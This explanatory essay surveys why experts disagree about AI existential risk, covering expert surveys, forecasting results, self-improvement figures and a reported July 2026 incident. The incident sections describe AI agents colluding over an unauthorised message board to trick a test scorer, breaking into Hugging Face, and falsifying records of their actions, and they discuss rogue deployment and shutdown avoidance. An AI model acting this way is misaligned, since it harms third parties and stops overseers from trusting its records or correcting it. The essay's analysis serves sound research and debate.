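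They also disagree about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan think that even without a solution to alignment, other ways of controlling AI will help to manage its effects. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree about weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes more capable than humans.

The workshop's failure resembles FRI's result. Two people who make the same predictions for the next few years cannot use those years to find out which of them is right. In the statement, however, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI repeatedly improves itself. In FRI's terms these are red flags, since the people who would learn most from them consider them unlikely. When a reader asked what observable evidence in the next two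 or three years would most change each side's view, the authors had no list yet, but said they were working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures early.

Forecasts would not settle all of the dispute. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, disputes six claims in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay. Some are predictions, such as the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. But two are about priorities, namely that governments should give less weight to "speculative" risks and should not prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate. Two people could agree on every probability in a conditional tree and still disagree about how likely a danger must be to justify action.

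## Surveys and interviews about the reasons for disagreement

FRI's adversarial collaboration examined the reasons of only 22 people, whom the organisers had chosen because they disagreed. Surveys give less detail about each person but can reach hundreds or thousands, so they can show how common a position is and who holds it. Most surveys on AI risk collect only a probability of catastrophe. A few also cover which scenario people fear, which objections they accept, or what they believe about a step in the argument.

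### Which catastrophe safety researchers expect

Ngo and Adamczewski had shown that there were many arguments for concern, but not how many researchers favoured each. To find out, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, questioned AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020. They wrote to 135 people, most of them at leading research organisations, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56 per cent. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was responsible:

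- "Superintelligence": a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Influence-seeking: people accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and these AIs fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
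- War: developments in AI turn a war between humans into an existential catastrophe.
- Misuse: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.
- Other scenarios.

Few respondents considered all the scenarios about equally likely, although the median answers were similar, at between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 per cent for "other". Of the respondents, 64 per cent gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10 per cent or less, and each scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. The average distance from the mean answer was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario, compared with about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

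The first three scenarios resemble routes to catastrophe on the MTAIR map, and the median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50 per cent. A typical respondent therefore attributed about half of the danger to war, misuse or "other" scenarios, most of which nobody had described in public. The 2019 diagram covered only accidents, so it may have left out much of what safety researchers worried about.

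The survey also helps explain why support for a sudden jump in AI capabilities had declined, which Cottier and Shah could not determine. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since they began working on AI safety or governance. Many had therefore changed their minds, but Clarke and colleagues point out that they may have done so because they came to think another catastrophe would happen first, not because they doubted a fast takeoff.

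The published results do not include each person's overall estimate of the risk, so readers can't tell whether two equally worried people feared different things. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 2 per cent and attributes half of it to misuse, while another puts it at 40 per cent and attributes a tenth of it to misuse. The second researcher gives misuse a much smaller share but considers a catastrophe from misuse four times as likely (4 per cent against 1 per cent).

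When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario tended to favour another, an author reported only weak correlations. These are hard to interpret because respondents had to divide a single total among the scenarios. If six answers must add up to 100 per cent and all vary by the same amount, the average correlation between them is −0.2, whatever people believe. The survey also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which may have weakened the correlations.

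On LessWrong, readers of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* found a problem in its definition of a catastrophe "due to AI", which covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. A nuclear war would count, for example, if an aligned AI would have prevented it but nobody had built one. The researchers had meant to include such cases, but agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped. Respondents were unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

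### Objections that machine-learning researchers raise

Clarke and colleagues surveyed people who already worked on AI safety or governance. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presented them with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Field used 42 of these interviews to design the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He had the language model Claude extract the main objections, then rewrote the top nine as statements for respondents to agree or disagree with.

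The recurring objections were that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, that current methods will not produce it, that AI is a tool without goals of its own, and that people can always switch it off. Field does not report how many interviewees raised each one.

He emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (about 10 per cent). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns of the table give average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

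| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
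| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

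The groups are smaller than the total of 111 suggests. Field gives the shares as 66.3 per cent academics, 16.3 per cent industry staff and 9.3 per cent safety researchers, which match 57, 14 and 8 people out of 86. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The differences between academics and industry staff could easily be chance, but the difference between safety researchers and the rest over whether the risks are overstated is too large to be easily explained by chance.

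Safety researchers hardly differed from the others on whether advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they differed far more on whether people can always turn such systems off. Similarly, Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters disagreed mainly about what happens after people deploy a dangerous system.

Academics and industry staff also doubted that existing methods can produce AGI, whereas the safety researchers tended to think they can. Sceptics therefore have quite different reasons for their doubts. Many of Field's respondents doubted that present methods would lead to a dangerous system at all, while FRI's sceptics expected very capable AI by 2100 but doubted that it would destroy humanity.

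At least 20 per cent of respondents must have agreed with two statements that seem to conflict, since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought those risks were overstated. Both views are reasonable for someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and often hears others put it at 50 per cent. But a newspaper could use the same survey to report either that most experts are concerned or that nearly half think the danger is exaggerated.

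*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines one disputed step through more recent interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviewees' most common concerns were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for internal use.

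### Tools and agents

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can turn it off and that the risks are overstated. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. These beliefs are related to how soon people want AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

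The finding supports the emphasis on agency in the 2019 diagram, but it doesn't show that experts fall into two separate groups. Field found the clusters by drawing a network of correlations between statements, and he chose the five statements with the strongest correlations. The three in the "tool" cluster all express scepticism, and the two in the "agent" cluster both express concern. If people were spread evenly along a single scale from unconcerned to very worried, the statements would form the same clusters.

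A person can also worry about AI as a tool, without believing that it will have goals of its own. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, and another was concerned about slow harms to society, such as fake news and growing inequality.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the disagreement

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with its premises. He asked respondents how well they knew four terms from that literature.

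| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
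| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the table this is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, and an unstated number had only heard of it. Respondents also had gaps in their knowledge of their own field. For example, 43 per cent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory.

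The evidence that unfamiliarity causes scepticism is weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Field describes this relationship as strong, but familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent (0.23 squared) of the variation in answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.05 and −0.4.

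The difference is larger for the term "scalable oversight". Of the respondents who knew it fairly well or well, 15 per cent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But the first group has only about 26 people, of whom about four agreed, and it may include the seven safety researchers. None of those seven can have agreed, because their average answer, 1.29, was too low for that. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out raises the 15 per cent to about 21 per cent and makes the difference much less certain. Comparing familiar and unfamiliar people within a single profession would be a better test, but the paper does not do this.

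Even a reliable correlation would not show that learning about alignment makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Knowing a term is also different from understanding the idea. Since 63 per cent of respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence" and 51 per cent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge, at least 14 per cent expected such drives without knowing the term.

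Field also ran an experiment, which avoids the problem of cause and effect. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that did not discuss existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading is also too little to learn the arguments well. FRI's sceptics studied them for far longer and hardly changed their estimates, which is stronger evidence against unfamiliarity as the main explanation.

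### Opinions on the steps in between

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey large enough to show how common some of these beliefs are among people who publish on AI. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

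Respondents considered how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. The table gives the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information | 83% |
| People use AI to manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, authoritarian rulers control their populations, or inequality grows (three scenarios) | 69–72% |
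| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |

In the same survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. So some respondents may take such a catastrophe seriously without expecting misaligned goals to cause it, or may expect it more than thirty years from now. Despite these worries, respondents disagreed about how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with about a third preferring a faster pace, a third a slower one, and most of the others the current pace.

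The list of options affects such results. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can consider a danger serious without thinking of it first.

The 2022 round of AI Impacts' survey, which had 738 respondents, asked directly about one claim from the maps. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Nearly everyone could be unsure, or respondents could be split between believers and disbelievers, with a few in the middle. A debate about the intelligence explosion would be far more useful if respondents were split.

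Researchers' opinions on whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and on when it will arrive can be less closely related than a map might suggest. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small survey of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews in October 2026. In it, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 66 per cent thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 per cent must have held both opinions, so for them the need for a breakthrough was no reason to expect AGI to be far away.

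The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now tracks opinions of this kind through monthly surveys of a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the project's purpose as finding out what these groups believe about AI and why. In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median date for an even chance of this was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The superforecasters in FRI's earlier tournament were much less worried than the experts. If this panel's superforecasters are similar, lower expectations of AI's capabilities cannot explain their lower estimates of the risk.

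### Different meanings of the same question

Everybody has to understand a survey question in the same way, and the difficulty of ensuring this led the MTAIR team to try sorting cards. The abbreviation HLMI, for example, has several definitions. AI Impacts uses it for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses AI Impacts' earlier results but describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard. MTAIR's definition differs from both.

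People may not answer consistently even when they see the definition. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2042, and for the automation of all occupations it was 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two dates ought to be close, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year difference. Anyone who uses this survey to fill in a map's HLMI node has to choose between the two dates.

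Researchers can also make mistakes when they report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed in line with a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23 per cent. The institute first presented this as the probability of rapid progress but corrected the wording after criticism, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes. An expert who is sure that progress won't be rapid might still answer 23 per cent because she expects that percentage of her colleagues to disagree. Another might give the same answer because she thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that nobody could deny it, and only her answer is a probability of rapid progress.

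### Links between answers

Percentages for separate statements don't show whether the same people agreed with them. In Field's survey, 35 per cent thought people could always turn AI off and 43 per cent thought the risks were overstated. The share who thought both could be anything from zero to 35 per cent. If the two groups hardly overlapped, persuading people that AI could resist being turned off would change few minds among those who thought the risks were overstated.

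Field's correlations show that the two beliefs tend to occur together, but not whether people hold one because of the other or hold both because they generally trust engineers. Finding a crux would require asking people how their estimate of the risk would change if they learned that AI could not be turned off. FRI asked its participants this kind of question about future events.

### Who replies

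Even simple percentages depend on who answers. If everyone who ignored Field's email disagreed with the majority about whether researchers should be concerned, the true share holding the majority view would be 8 per cent instead of 77. In the survey by Clarke and colleagues, the same assumption would reduce the share who had become less worried about the "Superintelligence" scenario from 69 to 38 per cent. These are extreme cases, but the true figures could still be well below the published ones, and the survey results would not reveal it. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* suggests that bias is likely because people who find the whole subject silly may not return the questionnaire.

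AI Impacts believes its survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues it sampled. This matters for the dispute over an intelligence explosion, since company researchers in the 2025 interviews took explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

Samples from events and interviews are more strongly selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard talk a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' risk question. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that its respondents, who were attending an event on existential risk, had been selected for similar beliefs. The reply accepted this and acknowledged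 that some had answered after reading memos that emphasised one particular risk, but said the memos probably had little influence.

Other people reply but decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Some considered the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, while others thought too little was known to estimate the risk at all. The second group's answers can't be entered in a table of probabilities. Leaving them out would overrepresent people who are confident enough to give a number, and recording them as low probabilities would misreport uncertainty as a belief that the risk is low.

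## How events have borne on the mapped questions

Most of the questions in these maps date from 2023 or earlier, and some can now be partly answered because AI has advanced since then. The evidence comes from scored forecasts, figures that AI companies published, and an attack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out on another company in July 2026.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had known answers. Four of these were about AI's results in mathematics, academic knowledge and reading. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

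| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Someone undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should have moved towards the experts. The Olympiad result alone favours them by 3.7 to 1 (8.6 divided by 2.3). The four results together would favour them by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four, so the combined evidence is much weaker.

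The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that their higher estimates of existential risk are right. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on all 38 questions and their estimates of several risks by 2100. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A sceptic could argue that specialists generally expect their own field to advance quickly, and that AI happened to be a field where they were right.

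Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. The result seems to support the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, but the AI results show where it can fail.

### Whether machine learning scales to general ability

One question in the 2019 diagram is whether present machine-learning techniques can reach general human level "without fundamental changes". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described systems that could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from simple errors in long tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues thought AI progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate by 2030.

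The wording of the question is now a problem because people can cite recent advances in support of either answer. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work through an answer. Someone who answered no in 2019 can call these techniques a fundamental change, while someone who answered yes can reply that the underlying systems are still neural networks trained on large amounts of data.

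These methods have not stalled well below expert level, which settles the matter for anyone who expected them to. The matter remains open for people who doubt that success on tests will extend to work that is harder to define and check. The attack in July gave researchers a reason to work on the safety of present-day systems whether or not those systems lead to AGI.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

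Self-improvement appears in the 2019 diagram and contributes to the intelligence explosion in the MTAIR model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control, which is another link in these maps.

AI companies have published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. The table includes several that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The figure for Claude's share of Anthropic's code comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, and the spending figure comes from an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) describes.

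| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code written by Claude | From under 5% before the preview release of Claude Code to 80% |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Productivity with Claude, as its staff estimate it | About four times as high |
| Anthropic | How often Claude makes better research decisions than human researchers | From 50% for 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 |
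| OpenAI | Share of research computing used by AI for internal coding | Rose a hundredfold in six months, as reported in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on AI | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

These figures show that researchers use AI heavily and produce more code with it. They don't show whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to sustain the acceleration without more staff or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues express that condition as

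(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1.

Each factor is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The paper puts the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimates the last factor at 6.5. The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

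Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, compounded. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have required a more than ninefold increase, so Anthropic's own fourfold estimate falls well short even at face value. Cunningham and colleagues consider that estimate very likely too high.

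But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity stayed flat over the first eight points and quadrupled over the last eight, each of those last eight added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

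Fast AI progress is weak evidence that the progress amplifies itself, because it can have other causes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this feedback with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Progress amplifies itself only if the number is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, more productive researchers make a company advance faster but don't change its reproduction number.

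The MTAIR map includes the possibility that slow experiments would hold back progress. This is still unresolved, partly because companies publish little about how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI. AI now clearly helps with AI research, but neither side has settled whether this leads to an intelligence explosion.

### Whether the most capable systems are agents

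The 2019 diagram also includes the question of whether the first AGI will be a single goal-directed agent. People have at least chosen to build agents, meaning AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The July incident showed that some of them will go to great lengths to complete a task.

While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software, the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident, drawing on six days of work at OpenAI on METR's behalf. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, though running in separate environments, used the board to help one another cheat, and that 700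 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The agents kept finding ways around obstacles, as people who answer yes to the 2019 question would expect. But they were not a single agent with unlimited ambitions, and most of what they did was aimed at passing a test. They also did not behave like Eric Drexler's specialised services. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators reports that some agents ended their own runs early so that the others could learn from the result.

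This cooperation is also relevant to Ben Garfinkel's optimism about systems in which power-seeking emerges only from interaction between the parts. In July, interaction made the problem worse, because one agent found a way to attack Hugging Face and hundreds of others were using the same method within hours.

Leading systems can therefore behave as agents, but it is not settled whether the first AGI will be a single agent with lasting goals. For some people, agency also means more than behaviour. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two sceptics accept that the agents broke rules and covered up cheating, but see little evidence that these agents did so of their own volition.

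### Whether training produces hidden goals

On the MTAIR map, a deceptive system must understand its training and care about what happens after the current round of training. Some evidence now supports the first condition. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

The evidence for the second condition is more ambiguous. Cotra describes cheating projects that continued across several agents' runs, and agents that helped the group even when this didn't help with their own tasks. This looks like concern for something beyond the current run, but it could also be a habit of cooperation that training had encouraged, with no lasting goal behind it.

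Greenblatt and his colleagues found that in more than 7 per cent of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying part of the record of their actions. The falsifications they saw were small tests that were easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

The agents in July misbehaved during a test and often wrote down why, so their behavior is poor evidence for the patient deception that worried the MTAIR team. It does show that a system can learn to conceal its actions for an ordinary reason, such as getting a better score. Whether training produces lasting hidden goals remains open, even for people who consider the incident a serious warning.

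### Whether people would notice a failure

The July attack is mixed evidence on the 2019 diagram's question about inconspicuous failure. People noticed the attack, but the victim, Hugging Face, was the first to report it publicly. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had found an AI agent in its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The following week, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, as NPR reported in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

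Greenblatt writes that, according to OpenAI's later account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. He and the other investigators looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether its safeguards worked. They discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate transcripts only on the second-to-last day of their investigation. Cotra adds that they could not rule out more extensive falsification, which would have been harder to detect.

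Outsiders also depend on what companies choose to disclose. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to make public as much detail as it did. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to the same article.

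The question is partly settled, because people can notice a large failure that harms another company. But known incidents can't show how many others went unnoticed, and that number matters most to someone who expects failures to be hard to notice.

The incident prompted a response, much as Carlsmith had expected smaller accidents to do. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had isolated the models involved, paused some training and strengthened its monitoring. The article adds that somebody still has to test whether these measures work.

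### Whether AI can spread by itself, and the other questions for 2030

As of early October 2026, no published finding appears to resolve the 2023 collaboration's strongest crux question, which is whether evaluators will find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown. The July agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company, but the investigators did not report that the agents had kept themselves running despite attempts to stop them.

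Lianhe Zaobao similarly distinguishes one break-in from a system that can hold resources for a long time and prevent people from intervening. It cites the February safety report's conclusion that AI did not then have all the abilities needed for a complete loss of control, and notes that this judgment needs updating as evidence arrives.

Cotra expects the gap to close quickly. At the end of August 2026 she wrote that within six months agents would probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running secretly inside an AI company. This would be a large step towards answering the question with a yes.

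However, the question might not cover the danger Cotra describes. It concerns agents avoiding shutdown outside a controlled environment, but in her scenario the agents stay inside the company, which keeps supplying them with computing power and building better models. The question could therefore resolve as no even if the agents had gradually gained control of the company.

Showing that AI software can copy itself would not end the dispute, because some sceptics think AI would also need physical abilities. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI that runs the mines, factories and power plants it needs to keep growing without human labour. A sceptic could accept that software can copy itself and still think self-sufficient AI is remote, and the debate would then turn to how remote it is.

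Another question from the 2022 tournament is whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. The question should be easy to resolve, but people who use a different definition of AGI may not accept his answer.

A much easier question, Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*, has already resolved yes, because OpenAI rated one of its own models "medium" or higher for autonomy by the end of that year. A company's rating on its own scale is weak evidence of whether a model could survive without the company's help.

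Most questions from the 2023 collaboration will resolve in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

### Why the same event can leave people apart

Bostrom and Ben Goertzel can each cite the July incident to support their side of their dispute. The agents misbehaved openly, as Goertzel expected early AIs to do, but they were already trying to hide their actions from the scorer, which fits Bostrom's warning of a treacherous turn. Cotra sees the incident as a warning and fears that later ones will be less obvious.

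Other commentators place the main fault elsewhere on the map. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company's neglect of basic engineering practices. She thinks that talk of machine autonomy lets the company avoid responsibility. Her criticism is close to the question of how careful developers will be, a crux that a commenter found missing from the 2019 diagram. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the term "normal accident", which refers to accidents that arise from a system's complexity. The term suggests that better behaviour by the AI or its makers might not have been enough to prevent the incident.

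These explanations can both be true, since agents can be willing to break rules while a company is careless about containing them. But someone who blames the agents will probably expect more capable agents to behave more dangerously, whereas someone who blames the company may expect competent security to solve the problem.

Two people can also agree completely about what an event means and still end up further apart. By Bayes' rule,

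new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if catastrophe is coming ÷ probability if it is not).

Suppose both groups in the 2023 study decided that the July incident was three times as likely if catastrophe was coming as if it was not. The concerned group's estimate would rise from 20 to 43 per cent and the sceptics' from 0.12 to 0.36 per cent, widening the gap from about 20 percentage points to about 43. The concerned group's odds would still be about 200 times the sceptics'. Evidence brings the two groups' odds closer only if it multiplies the sceptics' odds by a larger factor than the concerned group's.

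### People who changed their estimates

Cotra gives a detailed public account of changing her mind. Before the investigation, she assumed that only a few agents were involved and that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers to the test. She also had not expected the agents to communicate so much, to be willing to disadvantage themselves to help one another, or to try to manipulate records.

She concluded that, in seriousness, the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This does not mean she put the probability of takeover at 50 per cent. She gives no estimate of the risk from before or after the investigation, so we can't calculate how much any of the five surprises changed her estimate.

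Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace all of a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to an update by the AI Futures Project. The reasons include a new version of METR's measure of AI abilities and results from newly tested models. The earlier date might make him more worried about catastrophe, but the update covers only his forecast of AI's abilities.

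A better test will come in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute can ask whether the participants in the 2023 collaboration changed their minds as much as they had predicted.
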